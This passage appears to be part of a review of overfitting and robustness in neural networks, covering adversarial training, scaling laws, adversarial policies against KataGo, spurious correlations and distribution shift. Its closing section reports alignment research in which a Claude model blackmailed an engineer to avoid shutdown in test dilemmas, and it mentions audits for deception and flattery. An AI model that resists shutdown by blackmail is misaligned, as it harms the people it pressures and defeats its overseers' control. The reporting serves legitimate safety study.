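Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks and measured their robust accuracy. Each network had three stages, each with its own number of blocks and its own width.

In one comparison that held computation per image fixed, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose until the ratio of depth to width reached about 7 to 3, then fell rapidly. Depth here is the total number of blocks, and width is the sum of the three stages' widening factors, which are multiples of a basic width, so the ratio doesn't mean seven layers for every three units.

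Networks built to this ratio had robust accuracy about two percentage points higher than standard networks that needed similar computation. They also had about half as many parameters, so the gain did not come from having more parameters.

Adding depth alone was much less useful. The researchers tested 343 arrangements of depth in networks of 16 to 70 layers with fixed width, and found no substantial correlation between total depth and robust accuracy. The same was true of 512 arrangements of width. The placement of the layers mattered more, as the best networks had relatively few blocks in the last stage. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) likewise found that reducing either depth or width could make adversarially trained networks more robust.

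If superposition is a major cause of fragility, one might expect narrow layers to make a network more fragile, because they have fewer dimensions in which to keep features apart. The success of deep, narrow networks is some evidence against that. But a deep network can divide its features among more layers, and robust accuracy doesn't show how many features each layer holds.

### Why the experiments disagree

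The three main studies used different networks, training methods and measures:

| Study | Training | Measure | Effect of extra depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Lazy training | Average change in output | Less stable with He initialisation, more stable with LeCun |
| Peleg and Hein | Ordinary training on up to 32 images | Margin and test accuracy | Smaller margins; accuracy the same or lower |
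| Huang and colleagues | Adversarial training on full datasets | Accuracy under attack | No clear effect alone; helpful in place of width, up to a point |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers held fixed. Peleg and Hein added layers to a network, whereas Huang and colleagues got their favourable result by trading width for depth. When they changed depth alone, Huang and colleagues didn't find that deeper networks were reliably better either.

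The amount of data probably matters too. Many functions fit 16 images, and a deeper network seems more likely to learn a complicated one. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images rule out many of those functions. Adversarial training also constrains the network by penalising it whenever its layers amplify a harmful change enough to raise the loss, which ordinary training doesn't do. Residual connections can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein's small residual networks didn't benefit from depth.

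None of these experiments isolates the effect of depth in an ordinarily trained network with plenty of data. To do that, researchers would need to exchange width for depth at a fixed number of parameters and measure the margins. Until then, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that deeper networks are either more or less stable.

### A perfect fit at any depth

Greater depth doesn't rule out solutions that generalize very badly. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima?* (Guan, 2024) constructs networks of any depth that have zero training loss, the lowest possible, but fail on everything outside the training set.

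One example uses pictures of 3 × 3 pixels, with grey levels from 0 to 255. A picture is "dark" if all its pixels are below 128 and "light" if all are 128 or above. The training set contains every such picture whose grey levels are all even, about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ pictures. The network works as follows:

1. For each pixel, the first layer builds a set of narrow bumps that equal 1 at the even grey levels and fall to 0 at the odd ones.
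2. The second layer adds up the nine pixels' bumps and subtracts a threshold, so that the result is positive only if all nine pixels are at or very near training values.
3. The output is rescaled to give exactly the right answer on every training picture.

Changing one pixel by one grey level makes the output zero, which is neither "dark" nor "light". Only one in 512 of the dark and light pictures has an even grey level in all nine pixels, so the network is right on about 0.2% of them. Further layers pass the output on unchanged.

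The network needs only 2,315 units in its first two layers, far fewer than the number of training pictures. A bad interpolating solution can therefore exist even when the data vastly outnumber the parameters and contain no wrong labels. But Guan set the weights by hand, so the example doesn't show that training would find those weights. Such solutions were evidently not typical in Peleg and Hein's experiment, where even randomly drawn networks that fitted 16 digits classified about 83% of new ones correctly.

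Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, studied what training produces in the limit of infinite width and depth. In this limit, a network classifies a new input by a kind of weighted vote among the training examples. Each example's weight in the vote depends on the *activation function*, the simple function each unit applies to its sum.

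For one activation function, each layer turns the similarity z between two inputs into (z + z³)/2, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. After ten layers, a similarity of 0.99 has fallen to about 0.06 and a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.0007. Both are close to zero, so the network is useless for predicting quantities. It can still classify, because an example that started at 0.99 has over 80 times as much influence on the sign of the output as one that started at 0.5.

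Radhakrishnan and colleagues found three possible outcomes. Let A be the average value of the activation function when its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let A′ be its average slope.

| Activation function | Resulting classifier |
|---|---|
| A is not 0, as with ReLU | In all known cases, a majority vote: every new input gets the most common training label |
| A and A′ are both 0 | The nearest-neighbour method |
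| A is 0 but A′ is not | A vote in which influence falls with a power of distance |

The majority vote is completely stable but useless because it ignores the input. In the last case, if the power equals the number of dimensions, the classifier's average error approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows. Activation functions that achieve this exist for any number of dimensions, and for two or more dimensions, they can be cubic polynomials.

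We can infer little from these limits about practical networks of finite size. For example, ReLU networks need not become majority voters. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that wide and deep ReLU classifiers can also reach the lowest possible average error as the amount of data grows.

The infinitely deep classifier with the best possible average error is still vulnerable to adversarial inputs. A training example's influence grows without limit as an input approaches it, so the classifier reproduces every wrong label in its training data. Belkin and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to it, which means that with label noise everywhere and enough training examples, nearly every input is close to one the classifier gets wrong.

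## Training on worst-case inputs, and how far scale carries it

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause the most error, can reduce instability without anyone having to know its cause. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the method as a minimum over the parameters of a maximum over small changes to the input:

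min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the loss, f is the network with parameters θ, and δ is the change to training image xᵢ, whose label is yᵢ. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with *projected gradient descent*:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
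3. Pull back any value that has moved beyond the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each training step takes about nine times as much compute when it includes a ten-step attack.

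### Robust accuracy that falls as training continues

In ordinary training, developers can usually continue for as long as they like without harming test accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training is different. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and reduced the size of the training steps after 100 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% soon afterwards. As training went on, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but robust test accuracy dropped to 48.6%. They call this *robust overfitting*, and it also occurred on other datasets:

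| Dataset | Limit | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This is overfitting in the textbook sense, because a closer fit to the training data makes the network worse on new data. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them under attack. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust test accuracy, almost the same as the best version from the whole run, which had 53.3%.

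Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. A newer method called TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, but the plain method reached 57.7% on the same test when the researchers stopped training at the right time. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

No other remedy did better than early stopping by itself. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 44.8% with the best weight decay setting and about 51% with each of two ways of varying the training images. The one clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which gave 59.8%. More recently, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gave the attack and the network separate objectives and reported that this eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

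Double descent doesn't explain the decline. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that widening a network and training it longer both increase its effective complexity. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the two had opposite effects. As they widened the network, robust test error followed a double-descent curve, and the best result from each run kept improving. But at every width, training past the best point made the network less robust. Their runs lasted a few hundred epochs, whereas Kubo and colleagues' second descent took thousands, so robustness could still recover with longer training.

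These experiments show that adversarially trained networks do overfit, but that making them smaller would not help, because the wider ones were more robust even at the end of training. The overfitting argument tends to assume that if a network overfits, a smaller one would do better.

### The sudden collapse under single-step training

To save time, some developers replace the ten small steps with one large one. Rice and colleagues note that Wong and colleagues (2020) found a different failure in this kind of training. Robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, although the network still resists the single-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues called this "catastrophic overfitting". It is unrelated to the class of the same name in Mallinar and colleagues' scheme, which concerns average error on noisy data.

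For example, a network might classify an image correctly when every pixel shifts by the full 8/255, but wrongly when the pixels shift by half that much. An attack that jumps straight to the limit misses the error, while one that takes several smaller steps can find it. Training against the single-step attack can therefore lower the loss by changing the function so that the network is correct at the point the step reaches.

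The network has adapted to one weak attack rather than to particular images, so the natural remedy is to train with a better attack. Single-step training can also lead to robust overfitting, a slower decline in robustness that a better attack does not cure.

### Why resisting attacks can take more data

Rice and colleagues also cite Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 argument that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has 10,000 values. Each value averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and the values vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, with the signs reversed for dogs. An adversary can change every value of a new input by 0.1.

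| Training examples | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | practically zero | 71% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.5% |

With one training example, most of each weight is noise. As in the earlier linear case with 10,000 inputs, the effects of the noise nearly cancel on a random input but add up under attack. Training on more examples averages out the noise, leaving an attacker little to exploit beyond the real difference between cats and dogs.

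The training labels in this example are all correct and the classifier is as simple as possible, so neither wrong labels nor excess size explains the need for extra data. The example also fits Rice and colleagues' finding that extra images helped where regularisation did not.

### When a close fit to attacked data does no harm

Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) that robust overfitting can be harmless in a simplified setting. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses *attention* to weight each patch. In the paper's artificial data, one patch contains a signal of strength s that determines the label, and the other patches contain only random noise. The adversary can shift each patch by up to τ.

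The outcome depends on the number of training examples N and on the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = s / (σ√d)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of values in a patch. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If τ is well below s, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. The fit is benign if N · SNR² is above some constant.
- If τ is larger but still below s, the attack prevents attention from learning, so all patches count about equally and the network behaves like a linear classifier. The fit can still be benign, but N · SNR² has to be larger.
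- If τ is larger still, the network makes many errors on new inputs.

In the first two cases, training brings the loss on attacked training data close to zero, and for some constant C

robust test error ≤ exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/s)² )

If τ is half of s, an attack reduces the exponent to a quarter of its original value. A guarantee of at most one error in 100 million unaltered inputs then becomes at most one in 100 under attack.

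These conditions are far from those of real image datasets. Leaving out constants and other factors, d must be at least N⁴, so even 100 training examples would need 100 million values per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem also assumes that all the labels are correct, so it doesn't contradict Hao and Zhang's result that memorised label noise makes linear models fragile.

### What more parameters, data and computing power achieve

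Several studies have found that larger networks benefit more from adversarial training. Xie and Yuille reported in 2019 that extra depth makes adversarially trained networks more robust, although Huang and colleagues later found no clear effect from depth alone. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size and data together. They trained eight network designs with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, produced by image generators that imitate CIFAR-10. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training images D. For perfect synthetic images, one version is

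loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the loss that no amount of scale removes. This corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

Nearly all the networks used to fit the formula trained on each image only once, so they could not overfit from repeated images. Their robust accuracy still improved only slowly with scale. Overfitting is therefore not the only obstacle to robustness, though the formula can't distinguish among the other obstacles.

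A bigger network isn't always the best use of computing power. According to the formula, a leading earlier network, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and reached 71.59%. They estimate that the best use of 100 times as much computing power is to train a network with about 9 times as many parameters on about 11 times as many images.

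Their best network, trained on 500 million images with repeats, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. It took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That estimate extrapolates almost a billionfold, so small errors in the fitted exponents could change it by orders of magnitude. It also assumes that training methods stay the same.

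Progress since then has been modest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and all of them dated from 2024 or earlier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The top model's ordinary accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

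Across all 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at this limit, the average gap in ordinary accuracy was 12 points. It shrank to 7.6 points when Bunzel compared each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy in robust models therefore comes from researchers using weaker designs.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network trained without adversarial examples, but the network's answers are partly random, so an attacker has to average over repeated runs to find a harmful direction. The test used 20 runs per estimate. The result is a substantial gain over the best earlier randomised defence, which had 71.29% on this kind of test. The comparison with 75.28% is less meaningful because the attacks differ.

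Larger gains from size appear in easier tests. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the rate of successful attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions rather than a search for the worst change, and the models differed in training as well as size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that adversarial training of language models that classify text needs a smaller share of the original training compute as the models grow.

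### Altered images that no longer match their labels

Part of the predicted ceiling comes from the test itself. To fool a robust network, an attack sometimes has to change what the picture shows, even within the standard limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images. That limit is based on the assumption that any change within it leaves the object recognisable, which is reasonable for attacks on ordinary networks because their alterations look like faint noise.

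Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify those images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example when a picture labelled "horse" now looked like another animal.

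If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the formula's predicted ceiling. When the researchers removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain some of the network's errors, but the network is still about 17 points below the estimate for people.

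The human estimate is rough because the participants were few and belonged to the research team, and the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further. Both figures are near 90%, which suggests that invalid images cause the ceiling in the formula but doesn't prove it.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go avoids this ambiguity because the rules determine who has won. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by *self-play*, playing enormous numbers of games against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in *visits* per move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

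Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position, but they had no access to the network's parameters. The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early, which the researchers blocked with a simple rule. The second led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

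This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end home computers. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and its training took about 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and beat a top KataGo program even after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

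Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the retrained program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was *iterated adversarial training*, in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local windows, with a vision transformer. At 65,536 visits, the strongest ring attacks they found still won often:

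| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, version of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. Another attacker, trained against the nine-round defender, won 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Continuing the rounds would take a lot of computing power, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender against them.

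The champion Ke Jie was still describing the weakness in August 2026, when he said that people can beat the top programs by deliberately playing foolishly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not a test of the latest defences. Beating the programs by playing well is much harder. Shin Jinseo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, but had lost the previous game badly with the same advantage, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

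### Whether the Go programs are overfitted

KataGo trains on a continuing supply of new self-play games, so it has no small, fixed set to memorise. It also plays superbly in new games against ordinary opponents, so it has no obvious generalisation gap there. But many of the self-play games are of the same kind. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. A comment in *Go has been un-solved* estimates that rings originally occurred in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games, and notes that adding them to about a few tenths of a percent was enough for the network to start learning them.

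A second weakness, the "gift attack" found by Tseng and colleagues, is even harder to describe as overfitting. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer says that the rule almost never matters and that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. His best guess is that the network has "overgeneralised", meaning that it learned the usual pattern and missed a rare exception. Memorising noise would be the opposite mistake, because the network would learn exceptions it should have ignored.

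Overfitting is a better description of the defenders from iterated training. They usually beat the attackers they had trained against but lost to new ones that used variations of the same trick. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, so the defenders had probably learned to counter particular attacks without learning a general way to judge rings.

The vision transformer failed too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. They reason that a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions, and they suggest training against a varied population of opponents. They didn't test how the weakness changes with network size, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

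## Errors on rare groups and on data unlike the training set

The Go attackers searched for positions that were rare in KataGo's training. Ordinary users can run into rare cases without searching for them. They may also use a model on data that differ from its training data, which is called *distribution shift*. Nobody alters the input in these cases, so the failures are not adversarial examples, but they can be just as serious. More parameters make some of these failures worse and others milder, depending on what has changed in the data and how the model was trained.

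### A background that predicts the label for most birds

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 950 of its 1,000 training photographs the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The other 50 are mismatched, such as a duck in a field. The background is then a *spurious correlation*: it predicts the label in the training data, but it isn't what makes a bird a waterbird. Suppose also that the bird's shape gives the right answer for 90% of birds on either background. The classifier could follow either rule:

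| Rule | Average error | Error on mismatched birds | Training exceptions to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| Shape | 10% | 10% | 100 |

A large model can reach zero training error with either the background rule or the shape rule by memorising the exceptions. If it tends to memorise as little as possible, it will use the background. It will then classify the training photograph of the duck correctly but misclassify nearly every new duck in a field. Its average error will still be lower than with the shape rule, because mismatched birds are rare. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a misleading feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

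A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so developers can change which rule it learns by changing how much each error counts. If the 50 mismatched photographs get as much total weight as the other 950, the background rule has a weighted error of 50% and the shape rule 10%, so the small model does best by using shape. The extra weight doesn't have this effect on the large model, which can use either rule and still get every training photograph right by memorising the exceptions.

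Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in two image collections. They gave every group equal total weight in training and measured *worst-group error*, the highest error rate of any group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to say whether a person was blond. Blond men were the smallest group, at under 1% of the training images. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As they widened the network, average error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a real dataset much like the example above, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with only 90 adjustable features. Models that fitted every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

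Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. Small models relied on the shortcut too, so adding parameters did harm by making reweighting ineffective.

Sagawa and colleagues used artificial data to check that the shortcut was responsible. With 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the misleading pattern, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the misleading feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the large models did best on the worst group as well.

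They also proved why memorising less can favour the shortcut. Their linear model has one real feature, one misleading feature and many random inputs that it can use to memorise individual examples. Among the weights that fit every example with a set margin, training picks those with the smallest squared length. Memorising makes the weights longer, so

using the misleading feature: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_min/s²

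using the real feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c · n/s²

Here n is the number of examples, n_min is the number of exceptions to the misleading pattern, s² is the typical squared length of the random inputs, and a, b and c are constants. If exceptions are rare enough, relying on the misleading pattern gives a shorter weight vector. If there are also enough random inputs, worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a reweighted model without random inputs can keep it below a quarter. The proof requires at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, a far greater imbalance than in the experiments.

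If the number of exceptions determines which rule a network learns, discarding ordinary examples should help. Suppose a developer keeps the 50 mismatched birds and only 50 of the others. The background rule still leaves 50 exceptions, but the shape rule now leaves 10. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping a balanced 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With balanced data, adding parameters reduced both average and worst-group error.

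In the terms used earlier for overfitting, the large CelebA network had excess size when judged by its error on the worst group, but not by its average error. It also had a large generalisation gap on blond men. Yet the most effective fix changed the training data and kept the network large, which complicates the case against large models. That fix requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and developers often lack this information.

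### When fitting every example rules out ignoring the shortcut

A cleverer training method might fit every example and still ignore the background. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no method can. In their model, an input is

x = y · (μ_c + θ μ_s) + noise

The label y is +1 or −1, μ_c is the real signal, and μ_s is a misleading signal at right angles to it. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the misleading signal correlates with the label, and in which direction. The training data come from two sources with different values of θ, such as two hospitals whose X-ray machines leave different traces on the images. The training method may use information about which hospital each example came from. *Robust error* here means the error at the worst value of θ, which a third hospital might have.

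The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, and the noise is normally distributed with equal variance in every direction.
- There are more than 65 examples from each source, and more dimensions than examples.
- In the first source θ is 1, and in the second it is not too far below zero.
- The two signals point in random directions, so no method can know them in advance.
- "Fitting" means classifying every training example correctly with at least some fixed positive margin, which can be very small.

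Under these assumptions, for some signal strengths and numbers of dimensions, three results each hold with at least 99% probability. A method that isn't required to fit every training example achieves an arbitrarily low robust error. Averaging the training inputs, with the signs reversed for one class, produces a classifier that fits every example. But any classifier learned from the data that fits every example has a robust error of at least 50%.

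The 50% arises because such a classifier relies on the misleading signal at least as much as on the real one. Suppose the real signal adds 1 to the score for the correct answer and the misleading one adds 2θ. At the first hospital, θ is 1 and the total is 3. At a hospital where θ is −0.5, the signals cancel and the classifier can only guess. Where θ is −1, it is wrong more often than right.

With so many dimensions, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of its training examples. Every example from the first hospital contains the misleading signal at full strength. A method could cancel that signal by giving those examples little total weight, but then it wouldn't fit them with the required margin. The real signal μ_c is itself a classifier that fits every example and ignores the misleading signal, but the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the many others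 that fit equally well.

The theorem doesn't depend on wrong labels, so it supports the second premise of the overfitting argument in a new way, by showing that fitting clean data too closely can cause failures under shift. It's uncertain how widely this applies. Wald and colleagues prove that settings with such failures exist, and their construction uses at least on the order of N² dimensions for N examples, or about a million for 1,000 examples. The misleading signal usually has to be stronger than the real one. The theorem also compares models that fit the training data perfectly with models that don't, at a fixed number of dimensions, so it doesn't show that a large model will fail if it stops short of a perfect fit. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay lowered the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error.

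### Shifts under which extra parameters help

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reached a more favourable result for a different kind of shift. Suppose a model learns to predict men's weight from their height in one country, and someone then uses it in a country where men are taller. The inputs have shifted, but the relation between height and weight is the same. In their mathematical version, each new input is x + δ, where the shift δ doesn't depend on x or on the noise in the labels.

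The model is a random features network with p inputs and m ReLU units, and training picks the minimum-norm fit. Its overfitting is benign on ordinary data, but under shift some excess error remains however much the data grow, because

excess error under shift ≥ C σ² τ (p/m + v)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, τ limits the size of the shift, v is the share of the inputs' variance that lies in weak directions, and C is a constant. Going from m = p to m = 10p removes nine tenths of the first term and none of the second. A matching upper limit also falls with width, and it too has parts that width can't remove. Averaging several separately trained models helps in much the same way, but adds little once the models are very wide.

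This is consistent with Hao and Zhang's proof that benign overfitting leaves linear models open to attack, despite the apparent conflict, because an adversary chooses a change that lines up with the memorised noise. A shift that doesn't depend on the individual input mostly won't line up with that noise, and any accidental alignment weakens as width increases.

The proof assumes that n, the number of examples, is at most p^(1/4), where p is the number of inputs, so 100 examples would require at least 100 million inputs. Simulations with 40 examples and 40 inputs showed the same pattern, although they were far from meeting that condition.

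Von Berg and colleagues list Hao's result as positive and those of Sagawa and Wald as negative, but the three are compatible. In Sagawa's and Wald's settings, a pattern that helped in training reverses, as the background does in the bird photographs. Hao's setting has no such pattern. The true relation holds before and after the shift, and a wider network estimates it with less interference from noise.

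Practice often resembles Hao's setting. Hao and colleagues note that practitioners repeatedly report better results from larger networks when the test data differ from the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues also cite cases where extra parameters helped. However, a model can do well on average and still fail on a rare group for which a shortcut it learned doesn't work.

### Predicting failure from ordinary data

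Developers rarely know in advance how their data will shift, so a warning sign in the ordinary data would be valuable. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for one in a network's last internal layer, where the images of each class form a cloud of points. One of their measures, *effective dimension*, is roughly the number of classification-relevant directions the cloud extends in. Another, *utility*, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than necessary.

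In work presented as a conference poster, Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different designs and settings. All had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. The researchers then froze each network and trained only a new linear output layer to sort images into CIFAR-100's classes. Networks with a higher effective dimension did better on this new task. Across five designs, the correlation between effective dimension and CIFAR-100 accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 when CIFAR-10 accuracy was used as the predictor.

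These networks all fitted their training data almost perfectly, so how closely they fitted it can't explain why some transferred badly. Chou and colleagues suggest that those networks had overspecialised. For example, a network that only has to tell cats from dogs can discard coat patterns, which it would need to tell a tabby from a Siamese. Discarding useful detail in this way is a different problem from memorising noise.

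They then tested the measures on 20 ImageNet designs from the PyTorch software library. PyTorch offers two trained versions of each design, and the second is always more accurate on ImageNet. Where the two measures agreed on which version would transfer better to nine other datasets, they were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. But the measures made only one correct prediction out of nine for the largest vision transformer tested, and four out of nine for the next largest. Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor when the classes stayed the same and the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted.

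The study compares training recipes, but its figures also allow a rough comparison by size. The RegNet_Y networks range from 400 million to 16 billion operations per image, and the largest beat the smallest on all nine datasets under both recipes. With the first recipe, for example, the smallest network scored 43.0% on a set of car photographs and the largest scored 54.6%. Switching a mid-sized RegNet_Y network to the second recipe cut its accuracy on cars from 53.9% to 40.6%, although its ImageNet accuracy went up. On the car photographs, the recipe therefore mattered about as much as a fortyfold difference in size.

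### Alignment training that works only on familiar cases

Language models can also learn a lesson too narrowly. *Alignment training* is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, and one test of it puts the model in a fictional dilemma. For instance, the model may be able to avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe attempts at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to stop such behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests:

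| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on the advice chats, which resembled the tests much less, did best in the audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

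Calling this overfitting is only partly right. It matches benchmark tuning, since the training cases imitated the test and the score then overstated the improvement. It doesn't match noise fitting, because the examples showed the behaviour the developers wanted. Nor is it a textbook generalisation gap, because the model also improved on test dilemmas it hadn't trained on. The closest parallel is the bird classifier, although Waterbirds contains a few birds on mismatched backgrounds. Here, "refuse when the scene looks like this" and "refuse because it would be wrong" give the same answer on every training case, so nothing in those cases favours the second rule.

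Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mostly to gaps in the training data. Earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without the software tools that the model could use in the tests. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned about AIs from the general text it was trained on, including science fiction. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

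Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But training can have broader effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

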